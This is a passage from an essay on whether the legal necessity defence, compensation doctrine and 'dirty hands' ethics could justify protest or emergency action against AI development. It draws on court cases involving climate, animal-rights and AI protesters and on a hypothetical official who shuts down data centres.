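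The court gave a reason under each of three elements of the defence. A lawful government policy cannot count as a harm, because the political process has already weighed it. Blocking a tax office does not stop a war, because Congress or the President would still have to change the policy. A protester always has a lawful alternative, since she can petition Congress, even if Congress is very unlikely to listen.

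*Schoon* binds federal courts in California but not the state courts that try ordinary trespassers. Its reasoning also fits AI cases imperfectly. A protester who blockades an AI company looks like an indirect protester because she breaks trespass law, which she doesn't object to, but she also obstructs the work she thinks is dangerous. While the blockade holds, it has an effect without anyone else having to make a decision. The reasoning fits the official's order even less well, because the order switched off the system without her having to persuade anyone.

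The Washington Court of Appeals took a different view in *State v. Ward* (2019). Kenneth Ward, a climate activist, had broken into a pipeline facility in October 2016 and stopped the flow of oil from Canada. The trial judge refused to let him argue necessity. One jury failed to agree, and a second convicted him of burglary. The appeals court reversed the conviction because the judge had denied him the constitutional right to present a defence.

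Washington's version of the defence has four elements: the defendant reasonably believed the crime was necessary to avoid or minimise a harm, that harm was greater than the harm from breaking the law, he did not cause it, and he had no reasonable legal alternative. Ward offered evidence that he had worked on environmental problems for more than forty years with little result, and that civil disobedience had changed policy before. He also proposed to call climate experts. The court thought a rational juror could find his beliefs reasonable on this evidence. The word "minimise" mattered a good deal, because one man's act could not have averted climate change.

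In another Washington case, George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, stood on the railway tracks in Spokane in 2016 to protest against trains carrying coal and oil. The trial judge agreed to hear a necessity defence, but the prosecutor challenged the decision, and a different division of the Court of Appeals held that protesters always have reasonable legal alternatives. The Washington Supreme Court disagreed in 2021, in *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court*. It held that a legal alternative must be effective to count as reasonable, and that a defendant can use a history of failed attempts to show that an alternative was ineffective. The higher courts' rulings allowed Ward and Taylor to argue necessity to a jury but did not acquit them.

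California's courts have recently been stricter. Wayne Hsiung, a lawyer who co-founded an animal rights group, helped to organise protests in 2018 and 2019 at which activists entered two poultry farms and took birds they thought were suffering. He had first taken his evidence to the sheriff and the district attorney, who did nothing, and obtained a law professor's opinion that a rescue would be lawful. The trial judge refused to let him plead necessity, mainly because she thought the defence covers only harm to humans. According to a transcript published as *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025), she also thought that an immediate danger has "some inherent conflict with affirmatively organizing an event to combat it".

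On 30 April 2026, the state's Court of Appeal agreed with her about the planning. According to Simpson in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the activists had taken legal advice, hired a veterinarian, trained teams for different tasks and timed both protests to coincide with an annual conference. The judges did not accept that people who had prepared so thoroughly were responding to an emergency. They added that Hsiung had never used a statute that lets private citizens ask officials to act against cruelty.

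The court nevertheless overturned two of Hsiung's three convictions, for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Both are offences of specific intent, so the prosecution must prove a particular purpose as well as the act. The court held that an honest mistake about the law can show that the defendant lacked that purpose, and that the jury should therefore have heard that Hsiung believed necessity protected him. Although his preparations had defeated his necessity defence, the legal advice he collected while making them was his best evidence of an honest mistake.

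The attorney general's office complained that this lets activists turn their own moral code into a defence. Roemer (2026), in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*, reported in July that both sides had asked the California Supreme Court to review the case. A lawyer supporting Hsiung argued that even continuous cruelty is an emergency when lawful methods have failed and the police refuse to act. Someone who fears AI could make a similar argument about a race between companies that gets more dangerous every month. However, animal cruelty is already a crime in California, so Hsiung could say that officials were failing to enforce the law, whereas developing a powerful AI system is generally legal.

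### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

By the end of 2024, the protest group Stop AI wanted to argue necessity in court. It announced then that two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, would go on trial in January 2025 for blocking entrances and a road at OpenAI's offices, and would say that the blockades were justified because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". But the first member to stand trial in San Francisco, over a later blockade, was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties.

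On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of the group chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. Kaufmyn and the others refused. The police cited them and cut the chains.

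Kaufmyn disputed little of this. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported before the trial that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity. The defence had subpoenaed Altman, apparently to get evidence about the danger from the person best placed to give it. A court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, but Kaufmyn hoped to issue another if the judge allowed the plea. She guessed the trial would last about ten days with a necessity defence and less without one.

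By June 2026 the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment problems, Mishaan said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day inside counted as two. It also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

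She began her sentence on 14 August, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026), and was apparently the first person jailed for protesting against AI. She had said before the trial that she would accept the consequences, which may matter to the morality of what she did but is not part of the legal defence.

It is unclear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. Neither the district attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's two reports mention a ruling on it. The subheading of an Israeli news report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), says the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. This may mean that jurors heard the plea and rejected it, or only that they convicted someone who gave that fear as her reason.

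The defence called Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley who has long warned about the technology, and Kaufmyn was surprised that the jury convicted her after hearing him. His testimony doesn't settle whether the jury could consider necessity, because one of her charges was the same specific-intent trespass offence as in Hsiung's case. Under the April ruling, evidence about a defendant's beliefs can be relevant to that offence even where necessity is unavailable. Begert's instructions to the jury would settle the question.

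The meaning of the conviction depends on whether the judge gave the necessity instruction. If he did, the jury heard one of the world's best-known experts on the danger and still decided that Kaufmyn had not proved her defence. If he withheld it, the jury never ruled on the defence, and the case shows only that the judge found the plea too weak to put to them. Either way, the verdict would not bind a later court, and an acquittal would not have done so either.

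### Which elements a fear of AI could meet

Human extinction is obviously a significant evil, so a defendant who feared it would not face the trial judge's objection that Hsiung was protecting only chickens. But California courts look to public policy to decide which evils count. In earlier cases, they refused the defence to a woman who hoarded cats to save them from being put down, because state law allows shelters to do that, and to a protester at an abortion clinic, because abortion was a protected right. Both sides could cite California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems. It recognises catastrophic risk from AI as a public concern, but it requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and leaves them free to go on building. A prosecutor would argue that the legislature has considered the danger and chosen a remedy.

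A blockade creates very little danger, so it easily passes the comparison of harms. The official's order is harder to defend because three people died, but under the Model Penal Code the number of lives at stake would probably be enough to justify it. The defendant's sincerity is rarely in doubt. A few years ago she would have had serious difficulty showing that her fear was reasonable, but researchers inside the leading companies now give substantial odds of disaster, and she can call someone like Russell to explain why. She need not show that disaster was more likely than not. Someone who smells strong gas and breaks down a neighbour's door acts reasonably even if most such smells turn out to be harmless.

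But such expert evidence helps less than it seems to, because the defendant must have reasonably believed that the *act* was necessary. A witness who thinks that AI may kill everyone may also think that chaining a door will do nothing to prevent it.

The rule against pleading necessity when you contributed to the emergency is no obstacle for Kaufmyn, but it could defeat the plea of an engineer who spent years building the system she now wants to stop. She may be the only person who understands how dangerous the system is, and she understands it because she helped to make it. An official who approved the training run would have the same difficulty.

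**Imminence.** The law allows force against a gunman because he could fire at any second. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, said that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", but most people who fear AI expect the disaster some years from now and disagree about how many. In February 2025 nobody could point to a particular system at OpenAI that was about to escape.

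One can reasonably argue that imminence should not matter in itself. Courts require it because a distant danger usually leaves time for a lawful response. Where the last chance to prevent a disaster comes long before the disaster, insisting on imminence means waiting until it is too late. If Yudkowsky is right about AI, this is such a case. The Model Penal Code leaves room for the argument, but in California the decision in Hsiung's case leaves very little, since anyone who acts early will almost certainly have planned to.

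The official in (a) meets the requirement as well as anyone could when she gives the order, because the system is about to escape, but the order lasts for ten days. California's rules on escaped prisoners show why the length matters. In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), an appeals court allowed the plea, subject to conditions, to two women who had fled a prison after other inmates threatened them with sexual assault. The prisoner must face a specific threat in the immediate future, have no time to complain or know from experience that complaining is useless, have no time to go to court, use no violence against staff, and report to the authorities as soon as she is safe. Necessity covers an escape only while the danger lasts. By the same logic, it might cover the official's first night but not her tenth day, because by then she could have asked a judge or the legislature to take over the decision.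 *Lovercamp* also makes submission to the authorities a condition of the defence, whereas most of the law treats it as irrelevant to whether the act was justified.

**Lawful alternatives.** Under *Schoon*, no protester can satisfy this element, because petitioning Congress is always an option. Under the Washington cases, a defendant could describe years of open letters, testimony and lawful demonstrations and ask the jury to find that they had failed. She would still need to show that such efforts would keep failing, which is difficult while politicians are visibly taking more interest in the subject. Kaufmyn said after her sentencing that Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". This was a sensible change of plan, but it implies that there was a lawful route to try.

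The requirement that there be no adequate alternative distinguishes the official's cases. In (a) she meets it, because no lawful route remained when she acted. In (b) she fails the Californian test, however frightened she was, because an adequate alternative actually existed. In (c) the problem arises before this requirement is considered, because she had no good grounds for believing there was a danger.

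California's list of elements does not separately require that the act be likely to prevent the harm, but a person can hardly believe reasonably that an act is necessary to prevent a harm if it has no real chance of doing so. The police removed the chain the same day, on a weekend, so it cannot have delayed OpenAI's work by much, and rival companies were working as usual. Kaufmyn's better argument is Ward's, that civil disobedience works by changing minds and that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. *Schoon* excludes this argument entirely because it depends on what other people choose to do next. The objection is strongest where the protest was always meant as publicity, because the protesters could have sought publicity lawfully from the pavement a few feet away.

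A plea of necessity is therefore likely to fail whether the act is small or large. A harmless act, such as a blockade, is usually too small to prevent anything, while an act large enough to work will injure people and require the kind of preparation that persuaded the Court of Appeal that there was no emergency. The official in (a) avoids this problem only because she learns of a specific danger at short notice, already has the means to stop it, and does stop it. A group that set out to perform a pivotal act would lack the first two advantages and would have the third only if it succeeded.

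### The case of Daniel Moreno-Gama

By contrast, Daniel Moreno-Gama, accused of attacking Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail in April 2026, has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers have spoken of a mental health crisis. About an hour after the attack, police arrested him outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Goldman adds that he allegedly threatened to burn the building.

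On 8 July a judge set a date for the defendant's preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At a preliminary hearing in California, a judge decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial. The allegations remain unproven.

His lawyers' statements have the form of an excuse or mitigation, not a justification. In California, a plea of insanity would fully excuse him if he proved that he could not understand what he was doing or could not tell right from wrong. Short of that, his lawyers may use evidence of a disorder to dispute that he actually had the intention the charge requires. If a jury convicts him, the same evidence may persuade the judge to give a lighter sentence. A plain plea of not guilty does not commit him to any of these arguments.

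Kaufmyn wanted Altman and Russell as witnesses because her defence depended on the court taking the danger from AI seriously. A defence based on mental illness doesn't require the danger to be real. Running both would be awkward, because the more reasonable an expert makes the fear appear, the less it looks like a symptom, though a mentally ill person can also fear something that sane people fear.

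Necessity would be a very poor defence for someone who firebombed an executive's home. The attack would endanger everyone in the house and leave the company able to carry on, so the defence would fail both the comparison of harms and the requirement that the act be likely to avert the threatened harm, even before a court considered lawful alternatives.

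## What a justified actor still owes to the people harmed

A successful plea of necessity ends the criminal case but doesn't repair the harm. The owner of a broken door may still want money for it and an explanation of why it had to be his. Most writers on the subject think the person who broke it can owe him both, even though she did nothing wrong. They disagree about why, which affects how much he should get and who should pay.

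### Infringing a right without violating it

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who is caught in a sudden blizzard in the mountains, breaks into a locked cabin, and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm until the storm ends. Hardly anyone thinks he should have frozen to death instead, but most people think he must pay for the furniture. This is odd because people don't usually owe money for doing what they were allowed to do.

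Judith Jarvis Thomson had dealt with a similar case a year earlier in *Some Ruminations on Rights*. A child will die without a certain drug, and the only supply within reach is in a locked box on your back porch. You are away, so nobody can ask you. Thomson thinks anyone may break open the box and give the child the drug, even though you have a right that nobody do this without your consent. In her terms, people infringe your right whenever they do something you have a right that they not do, and violate it only if they also act wrongly. The rescuers infringe your right without violating it, because the child's life overrides that right.

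Thomson objects to the view that the rescuers act wrongly but have an excuse. They may be calm and may have weighed everything carefully, she says, so it is hard to see what the excuse would be. She tentatively suggests that an act is wrong and at most excusable if a bystander could truly say "You ought not go ahead." In variant (a) of the shutdown case, nobody who knew the facts could truly say this to the official, at least about the lost business. In (b), anyone who knew that a judge was available could say it, so the official violates the companies' rights even if terror excuses her.

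Other philosophers deny that the rescuers infringe any right. Shafer-Landau defends the view that rights contain exceptions, so that the cabin owner never had a right to keep out someone who would otherwise die. Feinberg objected that nobody has yet written out even one right with all its exceptions, so on this view we would not know what rights we have. Thomson asks why anyone would have to repay you if you had no right that covered the case. One answer is that you have a right that nobody take the drug without paying for it. But a blog post, *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013), points out that a hiker who pays would then have infringed nothing. Yet it seems that he owes the owner amends because he has already wronged him.

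Thomson saw the payment as a way to share a loss, not as amends. Some of her students felt that people who save a child shouldn't have to pay anything, and she answered that the child's need is a burden for everyone to share, including you. Suppose your box and the drug cost $100 and four people broke in. Together they would owe you $80, which leaves each of the five of you $20 poorer. She avoids the word "compensation" because the payment only reduces your loss until it is no greater than theirs. By contrast, according to Chapman's *Introduction* to a book on compensatory justice, Loren Lomasky holds that the hiker's justified intrusion upsets a moral balance that only compensation can restore. On a view like his, you would presumably get the full $100, and probably an apology.

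Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, argues against the assumption that the person who acted has a special duty to pay. He imagines that a computer fault sends someone an email, apparently from you, permitting her to do something that turns out to cause you a large loss. She wrongs you by acting on the email, but she had no reason to doubt it, so making her bear the loss seems unfair. Spafford also argues that the assumption conflicts with a plausible version of luck egalitarianism, the theory that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck alone. The official in the shutdown case could argue that she was in charge that week through bad luck.

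The case for making the actor pay looks clear with the hiker, but he is also the person whose life the cabin saved. Most emergency action against AI would be taken by one person but would benefit everybody.

### A sloop, a dock and a house

American courts settled cases like the hiker's early in the last century. According to Ploof's complaint, a storm caught him, his wife and their two children in a sloop on Lake Champlain in November 1904. He tied up at a dock on a private island, but the owner's employee cast the sloop off, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. The Supreme Court of Vermont held in *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908) that, if this account was true, necessity justified Ploof in using the dock and the owner was liable for his employee's act.

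Ploof had not damaged the dock. A year later, on 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm rose that no sensible captain would have sailed into. No tug would come, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it wore through, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves threw the ship against the dock repeatedly and did $500 of damage. The majority in the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910) agreed that the crew had shown good seamanship but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. If the ropes had snapped and the storm had carried the ship into another dock, its owner would have owed nothing. The court compared him to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented because they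 thought that anyone who builds a dock and contracts to take ships there accepts the risk that a storm will trap one.

Under the legal doctrine of private necessity, a person may use someone else's property to protect herself or a few others. The owner may not stop her, but she must pay for the damage.

Someone who causes harm to save a whole community, which the law calls public necessity, has traditionally owed no compensation. On 24 December 1849, as fire spread through San Francisco, the alcalde (roughly the city's mayor), John Geary, blew up Pascal Surocco's house and store with gunpowder to stop it. Within minutes the fire reached the site and went past it. Surocco had been carrying out his goods when Geary acted and could have saved more of them. He sued for $65,000 and the trial court awarded him $7,500, but the Supreme Court of California overturned the award in *Surocco v. Geary*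 (1853). It held that a person who destroys a house in good faith to stop a fire is not personally liable if the necessity is "clearly shown". Surocco's lawyer asked who was to judge the necessity, as Lord Coleridge would in the *Mignonette* case three decades later. The court answered that the person on the spot must use his own judgement, and that he would be liable if there turned out to be no actual or apparent need.

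Oddly, a company that damages a dock to save its own ship must pay for the damage, while a city that destroys one man's house to save itself owes him nothing. There are three common reasons for sparing the city. The first is that liability would make people hesitate. In 1788 a Pennsylvania court repeated the story that the Lord Mayor of London refused to pull down forty wooden houses in the fire of 1666 for fear that the owners would sue, and that half the city burned as a result. The second is that the house was about to burn anyway. The third is that destroying the house is not a public taking. The US Constitution requires government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but in *American Print Works v Lawrence*, a New Jersey case of 1847, the court held that the right to destroy a house in a fire belongs to individuals and not to the state.

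These are good reasons for sparing Geary but mostly poor ones for sparing San Francisco. The exception is that the house would have burned anyway, and that doesn't cover the goods Surocco was carrying out. Geary's own lawyers argued that if anyone had to contribute, it should be the people whose buildings survived. They were drawing on a shipping rule called general average, under which the owners of everything saved share the loss when a captain throws some cargo overboard to save the ship. The California judges hoped the legislature would arrange compensation. The Minnesota judges went further and remarked in passing that when public necessity requires private property, "compensation must be made".

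American courts are still arguing over whether the government must pay when police justifiably destroy a bystander's property. In July 2020 the police in McKinney, Texas, fired dozens of tear gas grenades into Vicki Baker's house and blew in its doors to reach an armed fugitive. Everyone agreed that they had acted properly. Her insurer would not cover the damage, which came to about $50,000. A jury awarded her nearly $60,000, but a federal appeals court reversed the award because the destruction had been objectively necessary to prevent imminent harm to people. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. In a statement on that decision in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, Sotomayor (2024) observed that the city would certainly have had to pay if it had razed the house to build a park. She also distinguished Baker's case from the old fire cases, in which the property would have been destroyed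 anyway. Another appeals court ruled against a shopkeeper in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), after police fired tear gas through his walls and roof during a 13-hour standoff. In October 2026, Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court still would not say who should pay.

### What one state owes another

International law has a similar rule for governments. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of experts, drafted articles on when a state is responsible for breaking its obligations. The General Assembly took note of them without turning them into a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily.

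Article 25 allows a state to plead necessity only if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states it had obligations to, or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the obligation itself rules it out or if the state contributed to the emergency. If the plea succeeds, the act is not wrongful, but Article 27 still requires the state to go back to meeting its obligation as soon as the emergency is over. Article 27 leaves open whether the state owes compensation for "material loss", and how much, so the states involved have to work that out between them.

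In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a system of dams on the Danube that it had promised by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia. It pleaded necessity, arguing that the project threatened its environment. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected the plea because the dangers were too uncertain and Hungary had other ways of dealing with them. Hungary had accepted that it would owe its partner compensation even if the plea succeeded. The court also said that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. This standard is more generous than the one Californian judges have applied to protesters, but it would not help most people who fear AI, because they do not claim that disaster is certain.

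### Owing an explanation

The patients' families might refuse money and still insist on an explanation. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, distinguishes answerability from liability (being open to blame or conviction). He argues in *Answering for Crime* (2007) that people are answerable to whoever has the standing to call them to account.

He illustrates the distinction in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). You come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and a man tells you he drove into it. You shouldn't blame him yet, but you can expect him to explain, and you can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. Swerving to avoid a small boy would justify what he did, but swerving to avoid a snail would only explain it, and he would still be to blame. He has nothing to answer for only if someone else was driving, or if he had blacked out at the wheel from a fit he could not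 have foreseen.

A criminal trial has the same two stages. First, the prosecution must prove that the defendant committed the offence, for instance that the official deliberately interfered with the companies' property. Until then, she need not explain anything. Once the offence is proved, the court may presume that she is guilty unless she offers evidence of a defence. She may legally stay silent, but the presumption will then stand. If her answer is good enough, the court acquits her, but it was still right to require one. Whether a court might punish her anyway is a separate question. Duarte D'Almeida argues in *O Call Me Not to Justify the Wrong* that Duff misdescribes how criminal law separates offences from defences. Even if he is right, the driver still owes an explanation.

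No court has said what an explanation of emergency action against AI would have to contain, but the general arguments suggest at least three things. First, she would have to produce the evidence she held when she gave the order, including the opinions of colleagues who disagreed with her. Documents from that night are worth much more than an account she prepares for the trial. Second, she would have to say which alternatives she tried or rejected, including whom she telephoned, why closing one data centre was not enough, and why she chose ten days rather than two. Third, she would have to say which harms she foresaw and what she did about them.

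The last part could count against her even in (a). She had no lawful route left, but there may still have been a less harmful way to carry out the shutdown. If she knew that hospitals depended on the data centres and could have given them an hour to switch to other systems, she was justified in ordering the shutdown but not in denying them that hour, and the families could fairly blame her for that. If she never thought about hospitals, the families could ask why not, given that she headed a national computing agency.

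Some of the evidence, such as how the system nearly escaped, might be dangerous to publish. She could show that part to a judge in private, though the families would then have to trust the judge. The state can pay her debts, but she has to give the explanation herself because only she knows her reasons.

### Who pays for the shutdown

Under *Surocco* the official would not owe the $4 billion if she could clearly show necessity, and *Vincent* gives little ground for making her pay either, since she gained only what everybody else gained. German law is less settled. Under section 904 of the civil code, an owner must let others damage his property to avert a much greater harm and may claim compensation afterwards, but de la Durantaye (2014), in *Von Schiffen, Stürmen, Stegen und Schäden*, points out that the code does not specify who must pay. When the actor was protecting somebody else, either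 the actor or the person she protected could be liable, and two of the leading American summaries of the law also disagree about which of them it should be.

Thomson considered whether it matters that the actor can't pay. Besides your right to your property, you might have a right that nobody take it without reimbursing you, and this second right might be harder to override. Someone who took your property knowing they could never repay you would violate it. Thomson thought that even this right could give way if enough was at stake, and the survival of a whole country must be enough. But the businesses still have a claim to compensation, and the official's inability to pay is a reason for someone else to pay them.

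The public is the obvious candidate to pay. If the country has 50 million people, Thomson's way of sharing the burden would cost each person $80, including the official and the owners of the businesses. The government might reply that the businesses would have lost far more if the system had escaped, just as Surocco would have lost his house. That is equally true of everyone who lost nothing in the shutdown, so it doesn't justify making the businesses bear the whole cost.

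The government might also say that it never ordered the rescue. The Minnesota judges answered a similar objection in *Vincent*. They imagined a visitor who falls too ill to leave a house, and they doubted that he could refuse to pay the reasonable worth of his host's care. If the official really did save the public, the public is in the visitor's position. A legislature could settle the matter by taking over her debts in an act of indemnity, but the businesses' claim does not depend on whether the legislature approves of what she did.

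The company that was training the dangerous system should probably get nothing. The *Vincent* court distinguished cases where the plaintiff's own property was the source of the danger. Section 228 of the German code, as translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* (2021), allows a person to destroy a dangerous thing if this is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. The company may even have to pay the other people harmed by the emergency action. In an old English case that the Supreme Court of Vermont retold in *Ploof*, a ferry carrying 47 passengers ran into a storm, and one passenger threw another man's casket overboard to save their lives. The judges held that the owner must bear his loss if only the storm was to blame, but could recover it from the ferryman if he had overloaded the barge. A company that ignored warnings about its system resembles a ferryman who overloaded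 his barge. If it took every known precaution, the comparison is weaker, though it still chose to build the system and hoped to profit from it.

Few of these claims would succeed in an ordinary lawsuit. Most of the $4 billion is lost trade rather than physical damage like the broken dock, and English and American courts seldom award damages for lost trade alone. A public fund would therefore help the businesses more than a right to sue.

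Thomson says that killing you to get the drug for the child would be impermissible, because your right not to be killed is much more stringent than your right to the box. The official, by contrast, did not set out to kill anyone, though three people died, and far more than one life was at stake. Robert Nozick, the philosopher whom Thomson was criticising, left open whether rights can be overridden when that is the only way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and (a) is about as clear an example of such horror as one could invent. Even so, a death cannot be divided among people as $100 can.

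The state can replace the patients' lost income and pay for their funerals. The United States has such a scheme for vaccines, which protect nearly everyone but very occasionally kill someone. It pays $250,000 for a death without requiring proof of fault, and a small tax on each dose funds it. But the money goes to the survivors, and nothing can repay the patients themselves.

The official could also go to the families, answer their questions and acknowledge that she overrode a claim the patients had on her. She would not have to say that she should have acted differently. If rights contained an exception for catastrophes, she would have infringed no right and would have nothing to acknowledge. That is hard to believe of someone who has just explained to a widow why the ward lost its computers, which is a good reason to prefer Thomson's account.

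**People abroad.** Foreign customers of the data centres would lose money too, and a clinic in another country might have depended on them. A state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their powers, so the government could not avoid responsibility by saying that she had acted alone. But the 2001 articles apply only if the shutdown broke an obligation to another state, such as a promise in a trade agreement. If it did, the government could plead necessity under Article 25, unless it had contributed to the emergency, for example by paying for the training run. If the plea succeeded, any compensation under Article 27 would cover only material loss. Oyarzabal (2026), a statement on compensation between states, notes that an affront to a state is instead addressed through "satisfaction", which can mean a formal apology. Strictly, states owe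 satisfaction only for wrongful acts, so a government whose plea succeeded would not have to apologise.

People abroad were also saved, so other governments should arguably contribute to the $4 billion bill as well as send claims. Split among eight billion people, it comes to 50 cents each, but no institution exists to collect the money. Foreigners also have no easy way to make the official explain herself, since they don't elect her government or sit on her jury, and a published account may be all they get. This would be a much larger problem after a pivotal act, because most of the people affected would live in other countries.

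## Whether someone who acted rightly should be punished

Suppose the official in variant (a) of the shutdown case has explained herself to the patients' families, and the public has compensated the businesses. The danger was real, no lawful option remained, and most people are glad she gave the order. Some philosophers agree that she did the right thing but think the state should still punish her.

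### The politician who orders torture

In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He flies to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds the city in the middle of a terrorist campaign. His side has captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, timed to go off within a day. The politician believes torture is always wrong, and said so often and angrily during his campaign, but he tells his men to torture the prisoner.

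Walzer thinks this may have been the right order to give, and that the politician is now guilty of a moral crime. Augustine thought a good soldier should be sad about killing in a just war, even though the soldier had done nothing wrong. In Walzer's view the politician has done wrong, so sadness isn't enough. He has to admit his guilt and bear it, and perhaps do penance, because he has no other way to show people that he is still a good man.

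The same article has a much milder example, in which a candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer later became stricter and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, accepted such acts only in a supreme emergency, when the survival of a whole community is at stake. The school contracts would fail that test, and the bombs probably would too. The official in (a) might pass it if the escaping system really could have destroyed the country.

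A utilitarian might reply that the politician feels guilty but isn't. On this view, moral rules summarize what usually works, and feeling bad about breaking them is useful because it makes people break them less often. Walzer answers that a man who accepts this explanation will stop feeling guilty, since he no longer believes that he did anything wrong. He compares two soldiers in a firing squad where some rifles hold blanks, so that nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. One soldier thinks the execution is right but hates killing, and nobody should begrudge him the comfort of not knowing. The other believes that the prisoner is innocent but takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him too, he can't have taken the prisoner's innocence very seriously.

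Walzer also rejects a view he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that success removes the guilt and failure confirms it. Success usually has many causes, some of them luck, and a good result doesn't change what the politician did to the prisoner. In variant (d), nobody will ever know whether the order prevented anything, so if Merleau-Ponty were right, nobody would ever know whether the official was guilty.

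### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Walzer compares three accounts of what happens to such a person afterwards. In the first, Machiavelli says a ruler must learn "how not to be good". Walzer takes this literally, so cruelty and deceit remain bad even when they work. But a ruler who succeeds with them wins power and glory, and people forget his crimes when they praise him. If he fails, his good intentions earn him nothing. Machiavelli doesn't describe what the ruler thinks of himself. By this standard, the official in (a) is simply a heroine.

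The German sociologist Max Weber described a leader who knowingly does wrong, gives up his soul for it and suffers from then on. Walzer wants politicians to have this kind of inner life, but he doesn't trust it as a penalty, because the leader decides for himself how much to suffer and nobody else can check. Some people who claim to suffer for their country are hypocrites, and others enjoy the suffering. Walzer also thinks the suffering should end at some point, because people don't want to be ruled by leaders who have lost their souls.

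He prefers the Russian revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins* (1949). One of them, Kaliayev, is supposed to throw a bomb at a grand duke's carriage, but he sees two children inside and can't do it. Two days later he kills the duke. In prison he begs the duke's widow not to seek a pardon for him, and he goes willingly to the gallows. He believes that the killing was right and that he must die for it. Camus wrote in a preface that political action which has to go beyond its proper limits "at least accepts death".

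Walzer finds this extreme, and wonders what punishment beyond death Camus could have wanted. He likes that the wrong carries a definite penalty, which somebody other than the wrongdoer sets and which the wrongdoer can complete. To set the penalty, people have to look closely at what he did, which neither Machiavelli nor Weber requires. Politicians can also never be certain that a crime is necessary when they commit it, and Walzer doesn't want them to reach that conclusion too quickly or too often. If he could, he would honour the politician for the good he did and punish him for the bad. But he sees nobody except a priest who could carry out the punishment. The Tsar's hangman executed Kaliayev, but politicians who do wrong in office seldom face anyone who can punish them.

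The official in (a) could face a criminal court, so that difficulty is smaller for her. A greater difficulty is deciding what her penalty should be. Kaliayev gives one life for one life, and he killed a man he held responsible for tyranny. The official caused the deaths of three innocent patients, so even her own death would not match theirs one for one. Nobody would propose hanging her, but if the penalty doesn't have to match the deaths, neither Camus nor Walzer offers another way to calculate it.

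### Whether anything is left to punish

The Canadian philosopher Kai Nielsen thought the idea of dirty hands was mistaken, as the title of *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007) suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called it "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". In his view, a politician who has to choose between two evils should choose the lesser, and does nothing wrong by choosing it. He will probably feel guilty, because he has acted against a rule that he rightly respects, but someone can feel guilty without being guilty. If Nielsen is right, the official in (a) needs sympathy, and punishing her would mean punishing an innocent woman.

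People who think some moral rules have no exceptions also deny that a right act can be wrong. But they would say that the politician should not have ordered torture, whatever harm the bombs did, and that he deserves the same punishment as any other torturer.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known answer to arguments like Nielsen's. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), he pointed out that a conflict between obligations differs from a conflict between beliefs. If you believe that a shop is open, and then learn that it closes on Mondays and that today is Monday, you give up the belief entirely. But suppose you have promised to help two friends on the same afternoon, and one of them turns out to need you far more. You should go to her, but that doesn't show that your promise to the other was never binding. You still owe him an apology, and perhaps your help another day. Philosophers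 call what is left over a moral remainder. Williams also thought that politicians who feel no reluctance about doing nasty things when necessary will probably also do them unnecessarily.

This seems a good answer to Nielsen. He assumes that once we know what the official should have done, we know everything that matters morally about her act. The dead patients' families would disagree, and their complaint makes sense if Judith Jarvis Thomson is right that a justified act can still infringe someone's rights.

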